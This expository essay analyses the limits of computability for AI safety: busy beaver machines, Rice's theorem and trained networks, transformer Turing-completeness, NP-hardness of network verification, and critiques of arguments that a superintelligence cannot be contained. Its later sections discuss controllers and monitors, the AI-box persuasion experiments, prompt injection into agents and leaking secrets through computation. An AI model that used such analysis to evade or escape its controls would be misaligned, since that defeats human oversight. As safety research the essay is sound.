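| 1,919, then 748 | May 2016 | Stefan O'Rear | No |
| 745 | July 2023 | Johannes Riebel | No |
| 643, then 636 | July and August 2024 | Rohan Ridenour | No |
| 588, 549, then 432 | July and August 2025 | Andrew J. Wade | No |
| 335 | 11 October 2026 | Jeff Ketchersid | No |
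| 254 | 13 October 2026 | Mira, using ChatGPT | Yes |
| 230 | 19 October 2026 | Elliot Glazer, using ChatGPT | Yes |
| 215 | 21 October 2026 | Vladimir Reshetnikov | Yes |

The 7,910-state machine relies on a result by the logician Harvey Friedman that has no published proof. The three most recent machines are better supported, because each comes with a file that the proof assistant Rocq (formerly Coq) can check. People wrote all three files with help from AI models.

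The 215-state machine has 430 table entries, which fit on a page or two. We can't prove the value of $S(215)$ from ZFC, because anyone who knew it could in principle run the machine for that many steps and find out whether it halts. The five-state proof can be carried out in ZFC, so the smallest $n$ for which ZFC fails to determine $S(n)$ is between 6 and 215. Aaronson conjectures that it is at most 20. Nobody knows whether the question of Antihydra's halting is independent of ZFC or just difficult.

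### Beyond proof from which axioms?

A single named program can therefore be beyond proof from ZFC. But if we add Con(ZFC) to ZFC as an axiom, we can prove in a few lines that Z runs forever. The stronger axioms, if consistent, still can't prove that a program searching them for a contradiction runs forever. For example, Matthew House has built a 493-state machine of this kind for ZFC plus an axiom about extremely large infinite sets.

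As with verifiers, the order of the quantifiers matters. For every suitable set of axioms, there is a program that runs forever but can't be proved to do so from those axioms. No single program is beyond proof from every set of true axioms, because if p runs forever, we could add "p runs forever" to ZFC. This would be no more useful than the algorithm that always answers "yes", because we would need some other reason to believe the new axiom. We have such a reason for Z, since mathematicians have worked with ZFC for a century without finding a contradiction.

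An AI system could have the same problem if its behaviour depended on an unlimited search of this kind. If ZFC is consistent, an agent that searched for a contradiction in ZFC and returned LAUNCH when it found one would be safe, but nobody could prove in ZFC that it is safe. Limiting the search removes the problem in principle, because we can run the search to the limit. The developer could also delete the search without changing what the agent does.

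### Only safety can be true and unprovable

If a program halts, there is a finite record of its run, and anyone can check each step against the program's table. This record is a proof that the program halts, and we can carry it out in ZFC or in much weaker axioms. Similarly, if a program returns LAUNCH on some input, that input and the record of the run prove that it does.

A finite record of a run can't by itself prove that a program runs forever, because it doesn't show what happens next. A proof needs some other argument, such as an invariant, and there may be none that follows from the axioms. A program can therefore be safe without being provably safe, even though harm of this kind can always be proved when it is possible.

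It follows that if "p never returns LAUNCH" is independent of ZFC, then p never returns LAUNCH. If it did, the record of that run would refute the statement. Anyone who proves that the safety of p is independent of ZFC has thereby proved that p is safe, though they must have used axioms stronger than ZFC. (A proof from ZFC that something is unprovable from ZFC would also show that ZFC is consistent, since every statement follows from inconsistent axioms.)

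A developer who has merely failed to find a proof can't reason in this way, because the system might be unsafe.

A program can also run for so many steps before halting that no one could write them all out as a proof that it halts. The six-state machine that holds the current record runs for more steps than a tower of powers $10^{10^{10^{\cdots}}}$ with 11 million tens in it, so no computer could complete the run. The proof that it halts, which has been checked in Coq, uses general rules that each cover an enormous number of steps. Even if a proof of harm is guaranteed to exist, there is no practical limit on how long it could take to find.

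### How common are the hard cases?

Hard cases are rare among five-state machines. The loop decider settled about 97% of them after running each for 130 steps. Of the machines that halt, more than 99.99% do so within 4,100 steps. Only one machine in 14 million needed an individual proof. Among six-state machines, about one in 25 million is still open.

These proportions could change as the number of states grows. In 2006, Joel David Hamkins and Alexei Miasnikov proved that a single algorithm can correctly decide the halting question for almost all Turing machines, meaning that the fraction of $n$-state machines it settles approaches 100% as $n$ increases. This is consistent with Turing's theorem, which requires only that every algorithm fail on some machines.

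Their proof uses machines whose tape has a left end, where the head starts. If a machine's table is large and chosen at random, the head moves left or right at random as long as the machine keeps entering new states, because each move comes from a table entry it hasn't used before. With many states, it usually takes a long time for any state to repeat. A random walk that goes on long enough will almost certainly step to the left of its starting point, which here means the head falls off the tape and the computation breaks off without halting. The algorithm runs each machine until the head falls off, the machine halts, or a state repeats. If a state repeats, the algorithm gives up.

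Almost all of these machines are easy because the head falls off the end of the tape almost immediately. The argument doesn't work for a tape that is infinite in both directions, as in the busy beaver problem, because that tape has no end. Hamkins and Miasnikov point out that their proof depends on the choice of model.

Other models give a different answer. Suppose programs are strings of bits in a language that ignores everything after an end marker. Let Z take up $k$ bits, including the marker. Among all strings of any given greater length, a fraction $2^{-k}$ begin with Z and run exactly as Z does. If ZFC is consistent, we can't prove from ZFC that any of them runs forever. This fraction is tiny, but it stays the same however long the strings become, so the share of unprovable programs doesn't approach zero.

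As with Pérez-Acle's random programs, these fractions don't give the probability that a particular AI system is hard to settle, because developers don't pick their systems at random.

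## Does Rice's theorem apply to a trained network, which is finite?

The hard cases so far all depend on something unlimited, whether an endless tape, a run that never stops, or an infinite set of inputs. A trained network has a fixed number of weights, each stored in a fixed number of bits. If its input length is also limited, a single pass through the network is finite, so every property of what the pass computes is decidable.

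### One pass is a finite table

A language model might have a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a *context window* of 1,000 tokens, the most it can process in one pass. Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, describe such a model as a fixed function from 1,000-token texts to probabilities for the next token, with shorter texts padded to that length. Since a pass always halts, we could write the function as a table with one row per input.

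Any semantic property of the pass is a fact about this table, so we can find out whether the model ever makes LAUNCH the most likely next token by running it on every input. The same algorithm works for every network with a bounded input. This is more useful than knowing that one of two constant algorithms must be right about any single program, because we know which algorithm to use. Rice's theorem doesn't cover this class of networks, because a single pass can't run an arbitrary program T for as long as T takes.

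Checking every possible input is infeasible, because there are $100{,}000^{1{,}000} = 10^{5000}$ of them. A computer that had tried a billion billion inputs every second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than $10^{36}$. Melo and colleagues also point out that a network with an $L$-bit input has $2^L$ inputs to check, which makes alignment decidable but intractable. They give $2^{80}$ steps as a tractable amount of work, whereas $L$ in this example is about 16,610.

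Generating longer text doesn't change the answer as long as the developer caps the number of tokens. Even without a cap, the text must eventually repeat if the model always picks the most likely token and each choice depends only on the last 1,000 tokens. After slightly more than $10^{5000}$ steps, some 1,000-token sequence must have appeared twice, and from then on the text repeats forever. We could therefore determine whether the model ever produces its end marker.

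### What "transformers are Turing-complete" assumes

Many papers claim that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, are Turing-complete. Agarwal relies on such results to apply Rice's theorem to some transformers. A class of machines is Turing-complete if, for every computable function, some machine in the class computes it. As Cui and colleagues point out, each machine must then accept inputs of any length, which a model with a fixed window can't do. The proofs avoid this limit by letting some part of the model grow.

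Pérez, Marinković and Barceló (2019), in *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures*, showed that a transformer with a fixed number of parameters can simulate any Turing machine. They let it produce as many outputs as the simulated run requires and represent its internal values as exact fractions with unlimited digits. Unlimited precision is a strong assumption, because a single fraction can then hold any amount of data. For example, 0.1011 could represent a tape containing 1011, with more digits for more cells.

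Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, instead count the intermediate tokens that a model generates before it answers. They prove that $t$ such tokens are enough to simulate $t$ steps of a Turing machine. If the number of tokens grows polynomially with the input length $n$ (as $n^2$ or $n^3$, for example), transformers can solve exactly the problems that ordinary programs solve in polynomial time. Without intermediate tokens, under standard conjectures, they can't even determine in general whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way streets.

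Merrill and Sabharwal allow the model about $\log(n + t)$ bits per number, where $n$ is the length of the input. This is just enough to number the positions in the text. A model with 16-bit numbers can distinguish only 65,536 positions this way, so a longer text needs more bits per number. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026) makes the same assumption.

Li and Wang (2025), in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, keep the precision and the number of parameters fixed but let the window grow. They use the window as a queue, where the model reads the oldest token and adds a new one at the other end, so the simulated tape gradually moves through the window. They prove that the window has to grow only in proportion to the memory the computation uses, even if the computation takes far more steps. Lengthening the window requires recalculating the codes that mark each token's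 position, but the other parameters stay the same.

| | Precision | Window | Tokens generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pérez and colleagues | Unlimited | Whole text so far | Unlimited |
| Merrill and Sabharwal | Grows with the text | Whole text so far | Depends on input length |
| Li and Wang | Fixed | Grows with the memory used | Unlimited |
| A deployed model | Fixed | Fixed | Capped |

Cui and colleagues conclude that most of these proofs are about a family of models, with a different model for each input length. They compare this to logic circuits. For any problem that a program can solve, one circuit solves it for 10-bit inputs, another for 11-bit inputs, and so on, but this doesn't make any one circuit a general-purpose computer.

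Removing the limit on the context window would not be enough by itself. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a single transformer with fixed precision can't do arithmetic on expressions of every length, even if it can read the whole expression. For example, the sums 1+1, 1+1+1, 1+1+1+1 and so on all have different answers. In a long enough text, rounding makes the position codes repeat and turns small attention weights into zero, so the model can't keep giving a different answer for each sum.

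### Software that handles longer texts

A deployed system can accept texts longer than its window, because the software around the model chooses which tokens to pass to it. Cui and colleagues show that this choice largely determines what the system can compute. Some coding assistants replace earlier text with a summary when the window fills up. If the software does nothing else, the system needs only a fixed amount of memory, however long the text is. It therefore has finitely many states, and we could in principle trace every path through them to find out whether any text leads to LAUNCH.

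The result is different if the software keeps the whole text in a queue, passes the oldest tokens to the model and appends each new token at the end. Cui and colleagues prove that these systems can do whatever a Turing machine can do with memory proportional to the length of its input, even if the model's window is only two tokens long. This makes "never outputs LAUNCH" undecidable for the class. For any program T and input I, we could build a system that reads a text, checks whether it is a complete record of T halting on I, and outputs LAUNCH if so. The check always finishes and needs little more memory than the record itself, but the system outputs LAUNCH on some text if and only if T halts on I.

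This construction requires a queue that can hold a text of any length. A real computer's disk limits the queue's length, which makes the question decidable. Software that lets the model read and write unlimited memory makes the system Turing-complete, which matters for agents.

### A network that always halts can still be undecidable

Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, study encoders, a simpler kind of transformer that reads a text once and either accepts or rejects it. They ask whether an algorithm can determine, for any given encoder, if there is a text it accepts. If we read "accepts" as "outputs LAUNCH", this is the safety question from earlier.

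They prove that no such algorithm exists if the text can have any length and the encoder's arithmetic is exact. Their proof uses a tile puzzle in which rules specify which tiles can go next to each other in a row and which can go directly below which. The aim is to fill a triangle with any number of rows, with one tile in the first row, two in the second and so on, beginning with one given tile and ending with another. No algorithm can determine, for every set of rules, whether this is possible, because the rows can represent successive states of a Turing machine's tape, and a completed triangle is then a record of a run that halts.

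For any set of rules, Sälzer and colleagues build an encoder that reads a triangle of tiles row by row, with each tile as a token.

1. The first two layers work out each tile's row and column from its position in the text.
2. The third layer compares each tile with its neighbours. If we number the rows from 0, the tile directly below one in row $i$ comes $i + 1$ places later in the text.
3. The fourth layer combines the results, and the encoder accepts the text only if it follows all the rules.

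The encoder accepts at least one text exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so an algorithm that answered the question for every encoder would also solve every puzzle. The result still holds if the precision grows only logarithmically with the text's length, as in Merrill and Sabharwal's model.

Melo and colleagues argue that if developers guarantee that an AI system halts, its other properties become decidable too. This is true of their main example, a network with a fixed input size, but not in general. Encoders always halt, yet their properties can still be undecidable. Rice's stronger result likewise shows that properties can be undecidable even when a checker only has to handle programs that always halt.

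We can decide whether a fixed-precision encoder accepts at least one text, even when texts can be any length. Sälzer and colleagues prove that if such an encoder accepts a text, it accepts one whose length is at most exponential in the encoder's size. An algorithm can therefore stop after checking every text up to that length. The bound holds because the encoder can make only a limited number of distinctions, so a very long text must contain a stretch that we can delete without changing the result. The length of this stretch must be a multiple of the period at which the position codes repeat, so that the remaining tokens keep their codes.

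The undecidability proofs use a simplified form of attention that uses only the highest-scoring positions. Sälzer and colleagues leave open whether the results also hold for softmax attention, which most models use. But a deployed model has fixed precision and a limited context window, and either is enough to make the question decidable.

### Why checking a network can still take too long

A problem is in *NP* if every "yes" answer has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. For SAT, the certificate is a list of true and false values that makes the formula true. A problem is *NP-hard* if a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for everything in NP, and *NP-complete* if it is also in NP.

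Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that it is NP-complete to decide whether any input in a given range leads to an output in a given range, for neural networks built from ReLU units, which compute $\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(z, 0)$. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić, 2020) says the proof of hardness translates 3-SAT into a question about a network. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether all the clauses in a list, such as "$x$ or $y$ or not $z$", can be true at once.

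We can do the translation by giving the network one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, where 1 means true and 0 means false, and writing "not $x$" as $1 - x$.

1. For each clause "$a$ or $b$ or $c$", compute a penalty $\text{ReLU}(1 - a - b - c)$. When the inputs are all 0 or 1, the penalty is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true.
2. For each variable $x$, compute a reward $\text{ReLU}(x - \tfrac12) + \text{ReLU}(\tfrac12 - x)$. This is the distance between $x$ and $\tfrac12$, so it is $\tfrac12$ if $x$ is 0 or 1, and less for anything in between.
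3. Output the sum of the rewards minus the sum of the penalties.

With $n$ variables, the output is at most $n/2$, and it reaches $n/2$ only if every input is exactly 0 or 1 and every clause is true. A fast algorithm that could always determine whether a ReLU network's output reaches a given value would therefore solve 3-SAT and every other problem in NP.

The question is also in NP, even though inputs can take infinitely many real values between 0 and 1. Each ReLU unit is either on (it passes $z$ through) or off (it returns 0). Once we fix which units are on, the network is a linear function, and standard methods can quickly check whether any input gives the required output, so a list of which units are on is a certificate. With $k$ units there are up to $2^k$ such lists, so the problem is finite but may be very large.

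Agarwal accepts that NP-hardness, not Rice's theorem, is the limit that applies to language models with fixed windows and finite precision.

In the finite case too, a violation is easier to confirm than safety. If a model can output LAUNCH, anyone given a prompt that makes it do so can confirm this by running the model. If the model can't output LAUNCH, a proof of that always exists, because the complete table of inputs and outputs is one. Some of the Turing machines in the previous section have no such proof. But the table in our example has $10^{5000}$ rows, and most computer scientists doubt that a short proof always exists.

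### How much harder does rounding make it?

Katz and colleagues' result is about exact arithmetic, but developers often *quantise* networks, storing their numbers in a few bits to save memory and time. Rounding changes the function a network computes, so a property of the exact network may not hold for the quantised one.

Henzinger and colleagues prove that checking quantised networks is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Those problems include everything in NP and probably harder ones. They translate formulas such as "for every $x$ there is a $y$ such that …" into networks by packing a truth table with $2^k$ entries into a single number $2^k$ bits wide.

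This doesn't make an ordinary quantised network harder to check than an exact one. The proof's description of the network is short only because it gives the width as a number, and $2^k$ takes only $k + 1$ binary digits to write. 8-bit numbers are too small to hold such a table. If the widths are fixed, an input that causes a violation is a short certificate, so the problem is in NP again. Henzinger and colleagues also note that their result allows more complicated requirements on the output than people usually want to check.

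Sälzer and colleagues' results depend on a similar choice. If we limit the text to $n$ tokens and add $n$ to the problem's size, finding a text that the encoder accepts is NP-complete. But if we add only the number of digits needed to write $n$, which is seven for a limit of a million tokens, the problem is NEXPTIME-complete. NEXPTIME is like NP, except that certificates can be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. For fixed-precision encoders with no limit on the text, the problem is NEXPTIME-hard if the position codes can be arbitrary. Polynomial-time algorithms provably cannot solve NEXPTIME-hard problems, but for NP-complete problems this is only a conjecture.

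### Is there a finite version of Rice's theorem?

A logic circuit is a finite counterpart of a program, with a fixed number of input bits and gates. A pass through a fixed-precision network is in effect a very large circuit. Some non-trivial properties of the function a circuit computes are easy to check, so the most obvious finite version of Rice's theorem, that all such properties are hard to check, is false. For example, we can run a circuit once to check whether it returns 1 when all the input bits are 0. The corresponding property of programs is undecidable because the run might never end.

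Bernd Borchert and Frank Stephan proved a narrower version. It covers properties that depend only on how many inputs make the circuit return 1, such as whether at least one input does. Every non-trivial property of this kind is at least as hard to decide as every problem in UP, the part of NP in which each "yes" answer has exactly one certificate. UP probably contains problems with no fast algorithm, but nobody has proved this.

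Boaz Barak and colleagues proposed another version in their 2001 paper on obfuscation, which means rewriting a program so that its code reveals no more than running it would. They conjectured that if a property of a circuit's function is easy to check from the circuit's design, it is also easy to check by running the circuit on chosen inputs, given a limit on the circuit's size. For example, checking whether a circuit returns 0 for every input could take about $2^n$ runs, because the circuit might return 1 for only one of its $2^n$ inputs. If the conjecture is true, no method that studies the design is always fast either. Proving the conjecture would also settle whether every problem in NP has a fast algorithm.

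These results are also about a whole class of networks. If a problem is NP-hard and P ≠ NP, every algorithm that always solves it must be slow on some networks, and increasingly slow as networks get larger. This doesn't imply that any particular network is slow to check, just as Rice's theorem doesn't imply that a particular program has no safety proof. For example, suppose a network is built from a 3-SAT formula in which every clause contains $x$. Setting $x$ to 1 and all the other variables to 0 makes every clause true, so the output reaches $n/2$. We can see this immediately even if the formula has a million clauses.

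Some networks may still be hard to check in practice, and a network's developer can use cryptography to make some of its properties infeasible for others to check.

### Does every checker need a larger computer?

Melo and colleagues accept that real computers have finite memory, but argue that a practical version of the problem remains. To check a finite computer, they write, we would need a much bigger one, then a still bigger one to check that, and so on without end.

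This argument has some force if the only way to check a computer is to simulate it. A computer with $m$ bits of memory has $2^m$ possible states. If it runs for more than $2^m$ steps without outside input, it must have repeated a state, so it will never halt. A second computer can check this by simulation with about twice as much memory, using $m$ bits to copy the first computer's memory and about $m$ more to count its steps. The real obstacle is time, since the simulation could take more than $10^{90}$ steps even with $m = 300$. The diagonal argument shows that a checker can't use much less than $m$ bits itself, but this applies only if the checker has to be right about every program that uses $m$ bits.

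A proof about one system can avoid simulating it by using its structure. Suppose a network's last step computes $-\text{ReLU}(z)$, where $z$ depends on billions of weights. The output can never be positive, because ReLU never returns a negative number. We can check this by reading the last step, which takes far less memory than running the network.

The regress also depends on each checker needing a larger checker of its own, but a proof assistant such as Coq uses the same small core to check every proof, whether it is about a five-state Turing machine or a large network. People can inspect that core once and reuse it. They still have to trust the core and the computer it runs on, but they don't need to trust a larger checker for each larger system.

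## What if one fixed system can run any program it is given?

A single pass through a network computes a finite table, but many agents can also write a program and run it on a computer. The software that runs the program, such as a Python interpreter, is a *universal program*, meaning one fixed program that can run any program it is given as input. Turing described the first one in 1936. Universal programs can be very small. In 2009, Turlough Neary and Damien Woods published a universal Turing machine, $U_{15,2}$, that has 15 states and 2 tape symbols, so its table of rules has only 30 entries.

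### One program, infinitely many questions

Let U be a universal program that takes the text of a program T and an input I, then runs T on I. U halts on this pair exactly when T halts on I, so an algorithm that could predict, for every input, whether U halts would solve the halting problem. No such algorithm exists, even though U is fixed and its code is known.

This is consistent with the earlier finding that any single program is decidable. That finding was about one yes-or-no question per program, such as whether it ever outputs LAUNCH. Here one program raises infinitely many questions, one for each input $x$. The result is

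$$\exists U\,\forall V\,\exists x:\ V \text{ fails to predict what } U \text{ does on } x.$$

We now fix the program before choosing the predictor, so the program is the same for every predictor. The input still depends on the predictor, and no single input makes every predictor fail.

U can output LAUNCH, because it can run any program, including one that outputs LAUNCH. But it is undecidable which inputs make it do so, meaning that no algorithm can give the correct answer for every input.

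### The containment argument

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies this kind of reasoning to a superintelligence, an AI far more intelligent than any human. It models the superintelligence as a program R that receives a description D of the state of the world and acts on the world according to its output. The function Harm(R, D) returns TRUE if running R on D would harm humans, and FALSE otherwise. A second function, Control(R, D), calls Harm and lets R run on D only if Harm returns FALSE.

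To prove that no algorithm computes Harm, they define a program called HaltHarm. Its input is a pair (T, I), and it has two steps:

1. Run T on I.
2. Run HarmHumans(), a routine that harms humans and finishes in finite time.

They assume that running T can't harm anyone, because T has no contact with the outside world, so HaltHarm does harm exactly when T halts on I. If an algorithm computed Harm, we could compute Harm(HaltHarm, (T, I)) and determine whether T halts on I. The harming problem is therefore undecidable, which is their Theorem 1.

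The proof resembles the one about LAUNCH, except that it uses one fixed program, HaltHarm, which takes T and I as data, instead of a new program Q for each choice of T and I. It therefore shows that no algorithm computes Harm(HaltHarm, D) for every D, which is stronger than the theorem as stated. Even a predictor designed for HaltHarm alone must fail on some input.

Alfonseca and colleagues extend their argument about HaltHarm to a superintelligence by assuming that R can simulate a universal Turing machine, that D can be any input such a machine accepts, and that R's language contains an operation that harms humans (Assumption 2). They then conclude that the containment problem is incomputable (Corollary 3).

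The assumption is slightly too weak for this conclusion. Suppose R runs any program that users send it, prints the result, and never calls HarmHumans(). R can simulate a universal Turing machine, and its language contains the harmful operation, but Harm(R, D) is FALSE for every D. The argument really needs a computable function $g$ that turns any T and I into an input for R, such that

$$R \text{ does harm on } g(T, I) \iff T \text{ halts on } I.$$

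HaltHarm meets this condition. So would an AI that always obeyed the instruction "run this program, and hurt someone if it finishes". But an AI that can run any program might not be willing to obey that instruction. Alfonseca and colleagues quote Turing's remark that a person with paper, pencil and rubber is in effect a universal machine, yet most people given the instruction would run the program and refuse to hurt anyone if it finished.

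### What "containable" requires

Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine *containable* if some control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm, "and allows it otherwise". The controller must block every harmful run and allow every harmless one. A controller that blocks everything meets the first requirement alone. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge this option and compare it to sealing the AI in a Faraday cage (a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals), which would give up the AI's benefits.

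They begin their formal argument by supposing that a superintelligence is already perfectly confined. They then consider whether experts could test it there and correctly decide whether to let it out. The theorem is about that decision and doesn't show that the confinement would fail.

The publicity was less careful. The Max Planck Society's *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines* announced that controlling a superintelligent AI would be fundamentally impossible. Iyad Rahwan, one of the researchers, said in it that the containment algorithm might never finish, and that nobody could then tell whether it was still analysing the threat or had stopped the AI. But under Control, R doesn't start until Harm has returned an answer, so the AI does nothing while the analysis continues. Its users lose its help, perhaps forever, and don't know whether to keep waiting, but they are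 not in danger from it.

The published paper is more cautious than the preprint by Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), also titled *Superintelligence cannot be contained*. The preprint's abstract claimed that containment is impossible in principle, while the later abstract claims this only for "total containment". The 2021 version also adds a paragraph comparing containment to checking source code, where approximate solutions have been useful despite an error rate that is "arbitrarily small, yet positive".

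This concession mixes two kinds of error. A controller that always gives a verdict must be wrong about infinitely many inputs to HaltHarm, because if it made only finitely many mistakes, we could correct them with a list and so decide HaltHarm, which is impossible. A controller that may refuse can avoid approving any harmful run, so that its only errors are refusals of harmless ones. The theorem also does not show that the error rate can be made arbitrarily small, since that depends on which inputs the system receives.

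### Controllers that refuse or intervene

Even when R is universal, a controller that may refuse can restrict R to a list of programs that someone has proved harmless. It can also remove the harmful operation. If U has no access to HarmHumans() or any equivalent, it can run every program without ever doing harm. Its safety then doesn't depend on whether it halts, which no algorithm can predict for every input.

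A controller could instead monitor HaltHarm as it runs and intercept any call to HarmHumans(). If T runs forever, HaltHarm also runs forever and the controller never interferes. If T halts, the controller stops HaltHarm just before the harm. It blocks every harmful act and no harmless one, without knowing in advance whether harm will occur. Theorem 1 therefore depends on the requirement that the verdict come before the run.

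Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) overlook this difference in *SoK*, a survey of security for language-model agents, when they argue that permissions fixed in advance can't secure an agent. Their proof gives the agent a prompt telling it to simulate a Turing machine M on an input w, and to perform a restricted action called DELETE_ROOT if and only if M halts. They conclude that no verifier can determine, for every such agent, whether it will violate its permissions. This is correct for an idealised agent that has unlimited memory and follows the prompt exactly. But a permission system doesn't have to predict the violation. If the agent has no permission for DELETE_ROOT, the software around it can reject the request.

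Shi and colleagues have a better argument about harm made up of permitted steps. An agent with permission to read email might summarise meeting notes or extract password-reset links. Listing the files in a directory is harmless, but it could be preparation for deleting them. A controller can reject the delete command when it comes. If only a certain sequence of commands is harmful, the controller can record each command and reject the one that would complete the sequence.

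The email case is harder, because someone must first define the forbidden uses in terms of things the controller can observe. Interception also comes too late if harm becomes unavoidable before the agent takes any forbidden step. For example, an agent might send a message that looks harmless but leads someone else to do damage a week later. To prevent this, the controller would have to predict events in the outside world. An algorithm for the halting problem would not be enough, because the controller would still need an accurate description of the people involved.

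### What a time limit costs

A developer can also stop U after a fixed number of steps $t$. A controller can then simulate U on each input for $t$ steps in isolation, block the run if it is harmful and allow it otherwise.

The drawback is that the simulation may take as long as the run. A much faster method can't be right about every input. Suppose a predictor P always determines correctly, in far fewer than $t$ steps, whether U does harm on an input within $t$ steps. We can build a diagonal program $d$ that uses P to predict whether U will do harm within $t$ steps when it runs $d$, and then does the opposite of what P predicts.

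P answers quickly enough that U can finish running $d$ within the limit, even though U takes somewhat longer than $d$ would take by itself. P's prediction is then wrong, which contradicts the assumption. Any predictor that is always right must therefore take, on some inputs, about $t$ steps divided by the factor by which U slows programs down. Pérez-Acle's bound for checkers of arbitrary programs thus also holds when the program is always U and only its input varies. The bound applies only to the worst case.

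A time limit also cuts off some runs that would have finished, including harmless and useful ones. No computable rule based on program length can set a limit that always avoids this, because such a rule would give a computable upper bound on the busy beaver function, and no such bound exists. A time limit alone also does not prevent harm that takes only a few steps.

Simulation is harder still if the system interacts with people or other computers while it runs. Its later inputs then depend on how they respond to its earlier outputs, which a controller can't determine by simulating U alone. Alfonseca and colleagues avoid this problem by including the whole state of the world in D, so the controller has all the information from the start.

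Gumbau Mezquita argues that limiting the hardware doesn't remove the obstacle if the guarantee must cover every finite hardware configuration. He relies on Trakhtenbrot's theorem that no algorithm can determine, for every statement of first-order logic, whether it is true in all finite structures. U gives a simpler example. For any particular memory size, we can simulate U on $x$ until it halts or repeats a state. But finding out whether U would do harm on $x$ with *some* finite memory would require solving the halting problem, since every run that halts uses only finite memory. The argument is correct about that class of computers, but a developer who knows which computers a system will run on needs a guarantee only for those.

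### Does an AI have to run arbitrary programs?

CSER's observation that engineers study particular programs doesn't fully answer Alfonseca and colleagues, because HaltHarm is a particular program. CSER therefore also challenges Assumption 2. It argues that developers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines, because the problems we want it to solve are not arbitrary. People can in principle carry out any program too, but they have reasons for choosing the ones they do.

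Alfonseca and colleagues consider the assumption unavoidable for the superintelligent machines they have in mind, because these would use Turing-complete programming languages and take the state of the world as input. But writing a system in a Turing-complete language doesn't make it able to run any program it is given, since a program that only returns 0 can be written in such a language too. A system that accepts a vast range of inputs also does not have to treat any of them as programs to run.

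CSER is right that this is a design choice. However, the developers of many current agents let them run code, and a coding agent would be much less useful otherwise. CSER expects an AI to run routines that are likely to finish and to help with its task. That is plausible when only the developer and a well-meaning user supply the inputs, but less plausible when an attacker can put instructions into a web page or document that the agent reads.

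CSER's strongest example, which it mentions only in passing, is that researchers have formally verified an operating system. An operating system runs whatever applications people install, so it is close to a universal program. A proof can show that the system enforces a rule on all of those applications, such as preventing one from overwriting another's memory, without predicting what they will do. This kind of proof restricts the operating system's design but not the applications, although Alfonseca and colleagues write that formal verification is available only for highly restricted classes of programs and inputs.

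The paper's discussion comes close to CSER's position. Alfonseca and colleagues point out that people run billions of programs without a formal guarantee and are confident, for practical purposes, that no app will start a nuclear war. They doubt the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, but accept that computability theory can't answer this question.

### Does it matter whether Rice's theorem applies?

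Fox raises a different objection, that containment may depend on how a machine computes as well as what it computes. He calls any set of machines a *trait* and points out that Rice's theorem covers only semantic traits, those that depend solely on what a machine computes.

Fox defines a contained machine as one that doesn't leak dangerous information through its outputs or through the process of computing them. Suppose one machine is contained, and another writes a secret on its tape, erases it, and then does exactly what the first one does. They compute the same function, but anyone watching the second machine's tape could learn the secret. Rice's theorem therefore doesn't cover containment, and Fox concludes that it may still be decidable.

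Fox is right about Rice's theorem, but Alfonseca and colleagues don't use it to prove Theorem 1. They argue directly from the halting problem, as Kang and Kim do for sandbox escape. The same argument shows that no algorithm can recognise every machine that is contained in Fox's sense, provided that running T leaks nothing by itself. The program in this case runs T on I and then writes a secret on its tape.

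Fox himself suspects that containment is undecidable, but for a weaker reason. He cites experiments from 2002 in which Eliezer Yudkowsky played an AI and tried to persuade a human gatekeeper, by text chat alone, to let him out. Yudkowsky succeeded in three of five attempts. This is some evidence that people are unreliable guards, but it is not evidence about whether an algorithm can recognise contained machines.

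Fox's objection is more effective against another claim in the 2021 paper, that we might be unable to tell when a superintelligence has arrived. Alfonseca and colleagues base this on Rice's theorem, treating intelligence as a property of what a machine computes. Fox replies that speed matters too. If ChatGPT had taken a year to answer each question, people would have judged its intelligence differently, even with the same answers. He conjectures that an intelligent machine must answer within some computable time limit that depends on the length of the question.

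This takes intelligence outside Rice's theorem, but it doesn't give us a way to recognise intelligence. We can check whether one run keeps to a time limit, but no algorithm can determine, for every machine, whether all its runs do. We can show this by changing the earlier program that ran T for $n$ steps so that it exceeds the limit instead of returning LAUNCH. Fox accepts that the question remains open until someone defines intelligence precisely. In practice, people judge intelligence from a finite number of tasks with a time limit, and any such test is decidable.

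Fox also concedes that we may not have to recognise whether an arbitrary machine is safe. He quotes Stuart Russell's remark that if we had to work out how to control a highly intelligent machine after receiving it as a black box, "we would be toast". Developers can choose what they build, but Fox worries that they are losing this advantage because they understand so little of how trained networks work.

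### A language model in a loop

Several researchers have shown that a language model can itself serve as the core of a universal program. Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, connected Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B to an external memory that stores named pieces of text. The surrounding software repeats a short cycle:

1. Fetch the next prompt from memory. If it is the word "halt", stop.
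2. Insert any stored values that the prompt refers to.
3. Send the prompt to the model.
4. Look for assignments in the model's reply, such as a new value for a tape cell, and store them.

Schuurmans wrote one prompt for each of the 15 states of $U_{15,2}$. Given a prompt and the current symbol, the model must choose the next state, the symbol to write and the direction to move. He limited the surrounding software to simple text matching and replacement so that it couldn't do the computation in the model's place. The model only has to respond correctly to a finite list of prompts, which he checked one by one, and it never needs the whole tape as input.

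*Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) removed the separate memory. The model instead uses one long string as a queue and follows 2,027 fixed rules. *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans, 2026) reduced the number of rules to 1,857. Each rule applies to two symbols and adds one or two new ones, and the reading position then moves forward by one symbol. Only 14 rules add two symbols, which lets the string grow.

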